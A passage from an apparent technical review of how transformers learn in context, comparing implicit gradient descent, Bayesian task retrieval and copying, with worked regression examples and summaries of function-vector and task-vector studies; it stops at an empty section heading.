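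Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, used a standard GPT-2 architecture with causal softmax attention. They fitted a new output layer at each depth to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. The predictions improved from layer to layer at about the rate of Newton's method, with each middle layer matching roughly three iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match this, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The transformers also performed well on problems where the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, on which gradient descent converges slowly.

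Fu and colleagues present this as evidence against gradient descent, but they note in a footnote that later work found a variant of gradient descent that can mimic Newton's method. Whatever the method is called, the layer-by-layer improvement is good evidence that these networks fit their demonstrations iteratively. It is also consistent with Akyürek and colleagues' finding that a single gradient step was the closest match only for their shallowest networks.

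Akyürek and colleagues also froze a trained transformer and trained a probe, a small separate network, to read $X^\top y$ (10 in the example) and the least-squares weights from its activations. The probe could recover $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the weights from around layer 12, the order in which a learning algorithm would need them. Probes did much worse at recovering sums like $X^\top y$ from a control network trained with the same coefficients in every prompt, which had nothing to learn from its demonstrations. This suggests that the network computes the quantities used in regression. But the result doesn't show which regression method the network uses, because gradient descent and closed-form ridge regression both use $X^\top y$. A probe also can't establish that later layers use the quantities it recovers.

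### What carries over to language models

All of these networks trained only on regression prompts, whereas a language model trains on text and its demonstrations are words rather than number pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested how the account might extend to language models. If a feed-forward network first converts each input into useful features, an attention layer can take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. They showed this for sine waves, where a trained transformer closely matched a network whose output layer had taken one gradient step. They also trained a two-layer network on prompts with inputs and outputs in separate tokens, as in ordinary text. Its first layer learned to copy each output onto its input's token, and the whole network then matched one gradient step. A language model could in principle use both mechanisms to fit a simple predictor on top of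 the word representations it learned in pretraining.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a much stronger claim: that in-context learning in GPT models is implicit finetuning, meaning that it works like further training of the model itself on the demonstrations. They dropped the softmax and split a head's output into the part that comes from the query's own text and the part that comes from the demonstrations:

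$$\text{head}(q) \approx \Big(W_{\text{zero-shot}} + \sum_i (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top\Big)\, q$$

The sum acts as a change to a weight matrix, and they called the vectors $W_V x_i$ "meta-gradients".

In von Oswald's construction, the corresponding vectors are prediction errors, so they come from the gradient of a loss. Dai and colleagues allowed them to be any vectors. Suppose a head attends to the inputs 1 and 2 as before but carries the values 7 and −5 in place of the errors 2 and 4. Its output for a query of 3 is $0.1 \times (7 \cdot 1 \cdot 3 - 5 \cdot 2 \cdot 3) = -0.9$. This equals a weight change of −0.3 applied to the query, even though a weight of −0.3 fits the demonstrations worse than 0 does. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* raises this objection by asking, "Of what function is the meta-gradient a gradient?"

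Dai and colleagues also tested GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six classification datasets, using up to 32 demonstrations. They compared prompting with a restricted kind of finetuning that updated only the key and value matrices and made one pass through the same demonstrations in the same order. Prompting also correctly answered 86% of the questions that finetuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89% in the larger.

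Some of that overlap is expected by chance, because prompting was far more accurate than finetuning overall. On the movie-review dataset SST2, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with demonstrations. Prompting correctly answered 91.8% of the questions that finetuning had corrected, slightly below its accuracy on all questions, so the overlap on SST2 is no greater than chance would give. The overlap was greater than chance on four of the six datasets.

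The internal evidence was the cosine similarity between the changes that prompting and finetuning made to attention outputs. This measure is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.19 and 0.23 in the two models, compared with about 0 for random changes.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) showed that these figures mean little. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output vector to length 1 before measuring how it changed, which gives both changes a shared component along the original vector. As a result, two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, have a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

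They also repeated the comparison on networks with random weights. These networks cannot learn in context, so any similarity must come from something other than a learned optimizer. On four of five datasets, the random networks scored at least as high as the trained one (0.09 against 0.05 on SST2, for example). A corrected measure of attention patterns gave the original claim more support, since the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets.

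Deutch and colleagues also identified a structural mismatch. In a forward pass, a layer can use only information from the layers before it, but in finetuning, its update depends on gradients sent back from the layers after it. They tried a version of gradient descent that respects this limit by updating each layer using only the error in that layer's own next-token prediction. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

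Shen and colleagues tested whether LLaMA-7B runs gradient descent in its forward pass by changing the order of the demonstrations. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. But the model's output probabilities varied considerably across ten orders of eight news-classification examples. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent becomes sensitive to order if it takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did in their experiments. But Shen and colleagues had measured two such methods and found both much less sensitive to order than prompting. This counts against an exact equivalence, but it doesn't support task retrieval, since order effects also rule out exact Bayesian inference on unordered examples.

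Their other main test compared output distributions. They finetuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight demonstrations, updating either the whole model or a single value matrix, where the constructions would place the inner model. They then compared the finetuned model's ten most probable next tokens with those from prompting. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. But the lists from copies finetuned with different learning rates and training lengths also mostly differed from each other, so little overlap with prompting is weak evidence that prompting is not a form of gradient descent.

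The accuracy results are more informative. Finetuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49% across the four datasets. It took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, about the same as prompting with only a few examples. If prompting worked like finetuning, it should need a similar amount of data. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may instead identify the task and rely on what it learned in pretraining.

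These results are strong evidence against the claim that prompting imitates finetuning of the language model itself. They are much weaker evidence against a small inner model fitted to the activations, which is all that von Oswald and colleagues constructed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every set of weights that might contain such a model. They also object that the constructed key and query matrices, which compute the attention scores, are over 99.99% zeros, far more than LLaMA's. This is a weak argument, because rotating the coordinates of the vectors involved would fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes.

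### When a context equals a change of weights

A later result avoids the linear approximation altogether. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query without the context, and $a_C$ the output with it. They proved that removing the context and adding

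$$\Delta W = \frac{W (a_C - a)\, a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

to $W$ leaves the result exactly the same. The proof takes one line: $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa + W(a_C - a) = W a_C$. The change has rank 1, which means that it is a single column vector times a single row vector. Blocks with residual connections also need an added vector.

The theorem is almost trivial when the weight and the attention output are single numbers. Let $W = 5$, and suppose the context raises the attention output from 2 to 3, so the product is 15. Without the context, a weight of 7.5 gives the same product. If the context raises the output from 4 to 5 for another query, the product is 25, and the matching weight is 6.25. The equivalent weight therefore depends on the query, whereas the weight of 1.0 in the gradient example gives a prediction for any query.

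Other researchers have extended the identity to more realistic networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) covers every position in the text, each with its own rank-1 change. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues proved versions for architectures such as Llama and Gemma. They tested their result on Gemma 3 with a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, they ran the model with the full text, recorded its activations and solved for weight changes that would reproduce them. The altered model, given no context, produced almost exactly the same probabilities as the original model with the full text.

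That prompt contained no demonstrations, so there was nothing to fit. The identity holds for any prompt, for recurrent networks and even for a network with random weights, so it can't explain why some networks learn in context and others don't. Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many other weight changes would produce the same outputs. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the model never computes it.

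They do connect it to gradient descent. Each token added to the prompt changes the equivalent weights, and each change is a gradient step on some loss. But they concede that this is true of any sequence of weights. Suppose a weight goes from 0 to 7 to −3. With a step size of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss $-7w$, and the second is a step on the loss $10w$. Neither loss has a minimum. Any path can be described this way if a new loss is picked after each move, so the path gives no evidence that anything is being optimized.

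The identity supports implicit optimization only if the equivalent weight changes reduce a loss chosen in advance. Dherin and colleagues offer some evidence that they do in regression. With suitable weights and linear attention, their formula reduces to the least-squares step derived above. In a transformer trained on regression, the equivalent changes reduced test error much as finetuning did and pointed in similar directions. Dherin and colleagues also looked for a single weight change that could replace the context for every query. In a one-layer regression model, they fitted one to up to 100 queries. With enough queries, it also worked on new ones, as the weights of a fitted predictor should.

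To test this directly in a language model, researchers would need to specify the inner model and its loss beforehand, find where the network stores its error on a demonstration, and alter that error. If the network is taking gradient steps, its answer should shift by the amount expected from a gradient step with the altered error. Neither Dai and colleagues nor their critics ran such a test.

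## When do the two accounts predict different things?

Bayesian inference and gradient descent can give the same prediction on linear regression, though writers often present them as rival explanations of in-context learning. Their predictions differ when a model's prior covers only its training tasks, because Bayesian inference then can't learn a new task from further demonstrations, whereas gradient descent can.

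### Where Bayes' rule and gradient descent agree

Take a predictor that outputs $wx$ for an input $x$. Suppose that the weight $w$ comes from a bell curve centered on 0 with variance $\tau^2$, and that each label is $wx$ plus bell-curve noise with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior for $w$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 - \frac{w^2}{2\tau^2}$$

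The first term penalizes a poor fit and the second penalizes large weights, as in ridge regression. The posterior is itself a bell curve, so its mean is also its peak, and the Bayesian prediction uses the ridge weight:

$$\hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

For the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), with both variances equal to 1, this gives a slope of $10/(5+1) \approx 1.67$ and a prediction of 5.0 for a query of 3. The true rule, $y = 2x$, gives 6. The prediction is lower because the prior pulls the estimated slope toward zero.

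Gradient descent on the ridge loss reaches the same solution. With a step size of 0.1, each step replaces $w$ with $0.4w + 1$, so the predictions for the query are 3.0, 4.2, 4.7 and 4.9, converging to 5.0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes ridge regression as the posterior mean and gradient descent as a way to approximate it when computation is limited.

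The two accounts also agree when a prompt has fewer demonstrations than coefficients, so that infinitely many weight vectors fit noise-free data perfectly. Gradient descent from zero converges to the shortest of these vectors, and the Bayesian estimate approaches the same one as the noise shrinks. Akyürek and colleagues found that their trained transformers matched this solution too. When they varied $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$, the ridge penalty that best described the networks was always the Bayesian one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The networks had evidently learned the prior from their training data, but this doesn't show which procedure they use, since gradient descent can include the same penalty.

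### What a network computes and how it does so

Akyürek and colleagues borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. A computational explanation describes what a system computes, and an algorithmic one describes the steps and representations it uses. A network can therefore compute the result of Bayesian inference by taking gradient steps.

Panwar and colleagues suggest a reason to expect this combination. They hypothesize that small transformers resemble gradient descent because it is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a few layers allow. This would explain why only the shallowest regression networks looked like a single gradient step, while deeper ones approached the Bayesian answer. Larger networks can compute that answer, since *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives a construction that performs ridge regression to any desired precision.

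Retrieval and implicit optimization therefore address partly different questions. Retrieval is mainly the claim that the prior covers only tasks from pretraining, while implicit optimization is a claim about the procedure. Experiments on a model's outputs can test retrieval fairly directly, but they can test implicit optimization only where the procedure detectably affects the outputs, such as through the error from stopping after too few steps.

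A network that does Bayesian inference also doesn't have to recognize the task before solving it. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on ten-dimensional regression tasks from two clusters, with a first coefficient of 3 in one and −3 in the other. At every prompt length, the coefficients implied by the transformer's predictions almost exactly matched the Bayesian average over both clusters. Computing that average recognizes and solves the task in a single calculation.

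### Two demonstrations and two priors

Now suppose the prior covers only two weights, −1 and 1.5, instead of a bell curve, because the model's training included just those two tasks in equal proportion. On (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared errors add up to 45 for the weight −1 and 1.25 for the weight 1.5. With a noise variance of 1, the odds in favor of 1.5 are $e^{(45-1.25)/2}$, or about 3 billion to 1. The model therefore predicts about 4.5 for a query of 3, while ridge regression predicts 5.0.

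More demonstrations widen the gap between the two predictions. Further pairs from $y = 2x$ add evidence for 1.5, which remains the closest weight on the list, so task retrieval still predicts 4.5. The ridge regression prediction moves toward 6, and reaches 5.88 if the prompt repeats the two demonstrations ten times.

A single output can still mislead. Two steps of plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 also give 4.5 here, because they stop short of the best fit. If the network averages the gradient over its demonstrations, its prediction also stays at 4.5 when they are repeated. The two models differ on another task, (1, 3) and (2, 6), where the two-step learner predicts 6.75 and the model with two stored weights still predicts 4.5. Experiments should therefore vary the task as well as the number of demonstrations.

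### Re-weighting tasks and shifting them

Training data probably contain families of similar tasks rather than a few exact ones, as in the clustered prior of Lin and Lee. Demonstrations change the clusters' probabilities (*component re-weighting*) and move their centers (*component shifting*). In one dimension, a cluster centered on $w_m$ with variance $\sigma_w^2$ gets the new center

$$\tilde w_m = \frac{w_m/\sigma_w^2 + \sum_i x_i y_i/\sigma_y^2}{1/\sigma_w^2 + \sum_i x_i^2/\sigma_y^2}$$

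where $\sigma_y^2$ is the noise variance. This formula contains both of the earlier predictors as special cases. A single cluster centered on zero gives ridge regression. As $\sigma_w^2$ shrinks to zero, the centers stop moving and only re-weighting remains, which is retrieval from a list.

The table compares the predictions for a query of 3. The cluster model has centers at −1 and 1.5, each with a variance of 0.05. The last column gives the predictions of a model that copies the label of the demonstration nearest the query. The longer prompts repeat the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4).

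| Demonstrations | Two stored weights | Two clusters | Ridge regression | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.80 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 4.50 | 5.57 | 5.88 | 4.00 |
| 200 | 4.50 | 5.94 | 5.99 | 4.00 |

After two demonstrations, the cluster model has already ruled out the center at −1, but its estimate has barely moved from the center at 1.5. Most of the later change comes from shifting away from that center, so the predictor has moved from task retrieval to task learning.

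Lin and Lee assign each cluster its own typical inputs, so the inputs alone can cause the early rise in error described above. For example, they gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by a question about the color of bananas. GPT-3.5 answered the second question in Korean, saying that bananas are yellow, instead of translating it. The demonstration apparently triggered question answering. Lin and Lee prove that error rises this way if the clusters are tight enough and the most misleading cluster predicts worse than the model does with no demonstrations.

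Lin and Lee cite GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, as a real example. Accuracy fell from 76.2% with no demonstrations to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several. Those figures alone can't confirm the explanation. Lin and Lee note that Xie and colleagues attributed a similar dip to the distracting format of few-shot prompts.

Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 demonstrations of a biased version of addition and scored its answers against both the ordinary rule and the biased one.

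| Demonstrations | Error on ordinary addition | Error on biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

The first demonstrations moved GPT-4 toward ordinary addition, and later ones moved it to the biased rule. This pattern fits retrieval followed by learning, but it would also fit a choice between two stored tasks if GPT-4 already had some version of the biased rule with a low prior, as with the flipped sentiment task described earlier. To rule out the second explanation, researchers need to control the model's training data.

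### How many tasks a network must see

Raventós and colleagues had that control. Their transformers switched from a list-based predictor to ridge regression once the number of training tasks passed a threshold. The switch is surprising because the list-based predictor has the lowest possible training loss for any finite list. Above the threshold, the networks approached ridge regression even though its training loss is higher.

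One simple explanation is that the networks stored the list imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each task on the list with a small bell curve and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still outperformed this blurred list. The threshold also grew only in proportion to the number of coefficients, from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 coefficients to $2^{16}$ for 32, whereas a list that covered the space of possible tasks would have to grow exponentially with the number of coefficients.

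Researchers disagree about whether the general solution lasts. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for four times as long and found that those above the threshold kept moving toward ridge regression. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports the same contrast between few and many training tasks, with error on new tasks eventually rising when training tasks are few and falling steadily when they are many. But Panwar and colleagues found that networks trained on 128 to 2,048 tasks first matched ridge regression and later drifted toward the list of training tasks. In experiments with sequences of balls drawn from urns, Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift even with many tasks.

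Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived when each solution should appear in the urn problem. With $D$ urns and $K$ colors, a network that stores every urn has to estimate about $DK$ numbers, so it needs more training tokens than that. A general rule, which counts the colors in the prompt and adds one to each count, requires about $K^2$ numbers regardless of the number of urns. When there are many urns, the network should therefore learn the general rule first, then switch to storing the urns once it has enough training data to estimate each one. Both predictions matched the behavior of small transformers without any fitted parameters. Transformers trained on only 32 urns predicted draws from new urns worse than uniform guessing.

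On this theory, the general rule always disappears with enough training data, unless something limits the network's size or training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. Their results suggest a second threshold, above which the network can't store the chains reliably and keeps the general rule indefinitely. Findings about whether the rule lasts may therefore differ because the networks differed in capacity and amount of training.

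In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) question whether the number of tasks is the right measure. They studied kernel regression, which fits a combination of fixed features, on the same kind of regression prompts. As its training data grew, the method first learned the average task, then a close approximation to the general solution, and finally the finer details needed to reproduce the list of training tasks. The general solution was, in effect, an underfitted version of the solution that reproduces the list. In transformers, too, making the distribution of training tasks closer to a bell curve substantially delayed memorization without adding tasks.

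The kernel result also weakens the inference from success on new tasks to implicit optimization, although such success is still good evidence of task learning. The approximation to the general solution is a polynomial of degree three in the numbers in the prompt. One gradient step from zero gives $\eta \sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x_q)$, which also has degree three because each term multiplies a label, an input and the query. A kernel machine can thus come close to a gradient step without layers that update an inner model.

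### Predicting which solution training produces

Wurgaft and colleagues tried to predict a network's behavior from the number of training tasks $D$ and the number of training steps $N$. They treat pretraining itself as Bayesian inference over two candidate strategies, the memorizing predictor (the list) and the generalizing one. The log odds between them are

$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

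Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and the last term is the penalty for its greater complexity. The team estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor requires. Early in training the penalty is larger than the loss advantage, so the simpler general solution is favored. As $N$ grows, the advantage can exceed the penalty. More tasks make the memorized list more complex, so the switch to memorization comes later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks.

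The model's output is then an average of the two predictors, weighted by these probabilities. With only three fitted constants per setting, the formula explained on average 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on regression. In all three settings, its estimate of the memorizing share correlated at 0.98 or above with the networks' measured position between the two predictors. These results strongly support a tradeoff between loss and complexity. However, the researchers chose the two candidate strategies themselves and fitted the formula only to outputs on training tasks. It therefore doesn't show how a network computes either strategy or how it would treat a new task.

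The running example shows what a test on new tasks could add. If a network gives the list a share of 0.4, it predicts $0.4 \times 4.5 + 0.6 \times 5.0 = 4.8$ after two demonstrations, the same as the cluster model. After 200 demonstrations, the blend predicts 5.4 and the cluster model 5.9. They differ because training fixes the shares in the blend, while the cluster model can keep revising its estimate as the prompt grows.

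### Copying as a third possibility

A model might also answer by copying from similar demonstrations, without identifying a stored task or fitting a rule. This explanation fits regression poorly, since Akyürek and colleagues found that nearest-neighbor predictors matched their transformers much less closely than least squares did. On other tasks, copying is the best way to learn. In the Markov chain experiments, the general solution was an induction head that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages over the states that followed. Gibson and colleagues located this circuit by disabling the connections between components one at a time. The circuit learns new chains without reducing an error or taking gradient steps.

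Memorizing networks used a different circuit. Their second layer pooled information from the whole sequence into a code for the chain, and a feed-forward network turned this code into the chain's transition probabilities. But Gibson and colleagues also showed that a minimal version of this circuit can generalize to new chains, so finding a compact task code doesn't prove that the task was stored in pretraining. The geometry of the hidden states may be more informative.

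One model can use several mechanisms within a single answer. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on segments of several time series, each with an arbitrary label. When a series resumed, the model needed the label to predict the first value, but it could predict the second by checking which earlier series the first value fitted. Separate circuits handled the two predictions, and the models learned to predict the second value earlier in training. Checkpoints of the language model OLMo showed a similar gap between the first and second tokens of a translation. Experimenters who score only one of these tokens could therefore miss one of the mechanisms.

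Changing one label at a time can help distinguish the three explanations. In the example, lowering the label of (1, 2) to 1 reduces the ridge prediction from 5.0 to 4.5, but leaves the model with two stored weights at 4.5 and the nearest-label copier at 4.0. Lowering the label of (2, 4) to 3 instead reduces the ridge prediction from 5.0 to 4.0 and the copier's from 4.0 to 3.0, but leaves the stored-weights model at 4.5, so only the ridge prediction responds to both changes.

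Varying the number of demonstrations can help distinguish the two accounts because the errors shrink at different rates. In the urn problem, Cagnetta and Christensen show that doubt about which known urn produced the draws falls exponentially with prompt length. For a new urn, the excess loss falls only as $(K-1)/2t$ when the number of draws $t$ is large, so doubling the prompt halves it. Performance should therefore plateau quickly on a familiar task and improve more slowly, but for longer, on a new one.

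The order of the examples is less useful for telling the two accounts apart, because order effects in language models are evidence against the idealized form of both. Panwar and colleagues found no such effects in their regression transformers.

The table applies these distinctions to any prompt with demonstrations. The retrieval column assumes a fixed set of complete tasks, and the optimization column assumes an inner model fitted by gradient steps.

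| Test | Task retrieval | Learning by optimization | Copying from similar demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Little effect while the prompt still points to the same stored task; a switch if another stored task fits better | The answer shifts gradually toward the wrong labels, even those of dissimilar demonstrations | Wrong labels matter mainly on demonstrations that resemble the query |
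| Novel mappings | The model uses the closest stored task or a blend of several, and some error remains | The model can learn any mapping that its inner model can express | Works if similar inputs have similar outputs; fails where the model must extrapolate |
| More demonstrations | Fast improvement, then a plateau that depends on the stored tasks | Slower improvement that continues until the number of layers or the inner model limits it | Improvement when new demonstrations are closer to the query |
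| Order | No effect if the model treats the examples as unordered | No effect for steps on the whole set; an effect if the model takes examples one at a time | No effect from content alone; an effect if attention favors recent positions |
| Internal representation | A code for the task, similar across prompts that share it | Prediction errors or fitted weights that change with the labels and improve from layer to layer | Attention from the query to matching demonstrations, with no need for a summary of the task |

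## What do function vectors show about how a task is carried?

If a model retrieves stored tasks, its activations should contain a code for the current task that is similar across prompts and doesn't depend on the query. In 2023 two teams found such codes and showed that injecting one into a model's activations, on a prompt without demonstrations, makes the model do the task. This may not favor retrieval, because a model that fitted a new rule to its demonstrations would also need to carry the result to the query.

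### Extracting and injecting a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry task information in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They ran it on few-shot prompts for a task such as antonyms and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the labels, so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. Some heads did much more than others to restore the probability of the correct answer. The team kept the 10 best of GPT-J's 448 heads and added up their averages:

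$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads, $\bar a^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on prompts for task $t$, and $v_t$ is the function vector. The team injected $v_t$ by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network.

Without demonstrations, GPT-J answered 5.5% of queries correctly across six tasks, and adding a function vector raised this to 57.5%. Both figures cover only queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued the phrase 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55.2%. Injecting a vector into late layers has little effect, which suggests that the vector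 triggers further computation rather than simply pushing the model toward certain output words.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole hidden state at one layer instead of selected heads. Their hypothesis was that a transformer $T$, given demonstrations $S$ and a query $x$, works in two stages:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The first stage, $\mathcal{A}$ (here a procedure, not a set of heads), compresses the demonstrations into a task vector, and the second, $f$, applies that vector to the query. A transformer doesn't have to work this way, since every layer can attend to the demonstrations and the query together. To separate the stages, the team computed the vector with a dummy query, such as "plum" in place of the real query "corn". They then ran the model on the real query without demonstrations, replacing the hidden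 state at the final arrow with the vector. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting, while models with neither demonstrations nor vector reached only 10–20%.

A task vector can override demonstrations that are still in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of returning the last item of a list and injected the vector for returning the first item. The model returned the first item 78% of the time.

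In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) obtained similar vectors from the heads whose outputs departed most from their average behavior on ordinary text. These vectors transferred about as well as those from Todd and colleagues' method, so function vectors are unlikely to be an artifact of one way of choosing heads. Adler and colleagues describe their measure as compatible with any account of in-context learning, including gradient descent.

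### Whether few-shot prompting depends on these heads

Injection shows only that a vector is enough to trigger a task. The ablations by Yin and Steinhardt, described earlier, show that the model also relies on it when demonstrations are present. They had to deal with a confound, because heads that score high on the function-vector measure also tend to score fairly high as token induction heads. The top 2% on each measure hardly overlap (in seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups), but the top function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

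This correlation can make induction heads look more important than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads, including any that were also top function-vector heads, accuracy fell more than when they disabled random heads. Disabling function-vector heads but leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially. The gap between the effects of disabling the two kinds of head widened with model size, from almost nothing at 70 million parameters to a large one at 7 billion.

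Some damage is expected because the function-vector score already measures how much a head helps with few-shot answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this circularity by scoring heads on 26 tasks and measuring accuracy on 19 others, though four of the 19 were variants of existing tasks.

In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads only around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so a model can apparently do some in-context learning before it has much of a function-vector mechanism. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores that later fell, and no head showed the reverse shift. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism, but they did not test this by removing induction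 heads during training.

### How separate demonstrations combine

Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which hides how the demonstrations in a single prompt produce its vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a function vector for each prompt separately. They then masked the attention of the last token so that it could see only the query and one demonstration, which gave a vector $v_i$ for each demonstration. Finally, they tried to rebuild the full vector as a weighted sum:

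$$v_{\text{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ depended on a demonstration's position but were the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma-2-2B, the reconstructed vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, and a mean $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.875. Injecting the reconstructed vectors recovered most of the accuracy that the real ones gave.

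A single set of fixed weights could have fitted badly, even though an attention head always outputs a weighted sum. The attention weights in that sum depend on the whole prompt.

The controls are a better reason for caution. When Wang and colleagues paired each full vector with demonstration vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and $R^2$ was often 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the fit must therefore come from a direction that all prompts for a task share, and only the remaining improvement depends on the particular demonstrations. The evidence is also thinner for longer prompts, where $R^2$ ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 in a 20-shot check on two tasks and two Gemma models. For short prompts, a weighted sum of demonstration vectors approximates the full vector well, which is consistent with the conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*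 (2025) that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

The weights change when some demonstrations are more informative than others. Consider this prompt:

> let → let
> make → made
> set → set
> swim →

The demonstration "let → let" is ambiguous because it fits both the past tense and plain copying, while "make → made" fits only the past tense. Wang and colleagues built prompts with about two ambiguous demonstrations for each unambiguous one. They compared the intact model with a version in which the demonstrations could not attend to one another. In ten-shot past-tense prompts, three demonstrations were unambiguous, so an even split would give those three 30% of the attention. The three received 32% when demonstrations could not attend to one another and 61% in the intact model.

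The fitted weights moved in the same direction. In five-shot prompts where the second and fourth demonstrations were unambiguous, their weights rose from 0.21 to 0.39 and from 0.32 to 0.50. The weight of the last demonstration, which was ambiguous, fell from 0.35 to about zero, even though these heads otherwise tend to favor recent examples.

The team tested whether this shift in attention improves the vector by combining attention patterns from one version of the model with the copied content from the other. On ambiguous prompts, the attention patterns made a noticeable difference in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and setting, while the copied content did so in 56. On ordinary prompts, letting the demonstrations interact had no noticeable effect in 48 of 90 combinations. Interaction seems to matter mainly when the model has to work out which demonstrations to rely on.

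### Why a sum fits both accounts

Both accounts predict additivity, so finding it does not favor either one. Suppose a model is choosing between the past tense and copying. Under Bayes' rule, as in the flipped sentiment task, each demonstration adds its own term to the log odds of the past tense. "Let → let" is equally likely under both tasks, so it adds zero. If "make → made" has a probability of 0.9 under the past tense and 0.01 under copying, it adds $\log 90 \approx 4.5$.

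A gradient step is also a sum over demonstrations, with each term proportional to the inner model's error on that demonstration. If the inner model starts by copying its input, it already gets "let → let" right, so that demonstration adds nothing to the step, while "make → made" produces an error and changes the weights. With a suitable initialization, gradient descent can therefore also give less weight to ambiguous demonstrations.

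Both accounts also allow one demonstration to change the effect of another, so observing this doesn't distinguish them. Under Bayes' rule, a demonstration provides the same evidence regardless of the others, but its effect on the posterior depends on which tasks remain plausible. For example, an English word paired with a translation that is correct in both Japanese and Chinese helps rule out French, but has no effect once only Japanese and Chinese remain. In gradient descent with several steps, a demonstration's effect also depends on the others, because the error on it shrinks as the inner model learns from them.

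The results do count against one specific mechanism. In the single-layer construction of von Oswald and colleagues, a head weights each demonstration by the similarity between its input and the query. Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads instead favor demonstrations that identify the task. Replacing the query mostly changed how much attention the demonstrations received in total, while replacing the demonstrations changed which ones the heads preferred. (Capitalization was an exception.)

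Hendel and colleagues' dummy query supports the same conclusion. In the earlier regression example, the attention layer outputs 3.0 for a query of 3. If an experimenter moves that output to a prompt with a query of 6, the result is still 3.0, whereas applying the fitted weight of 1.0 would give 6.0. The output of such a layer answers only one query, so it can't serve as a task vector. A deeper network that computes the weight first and applies it later would pass this test, so the test doesn't rule out implicit optimization in general.

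### A code that appears just before the answer
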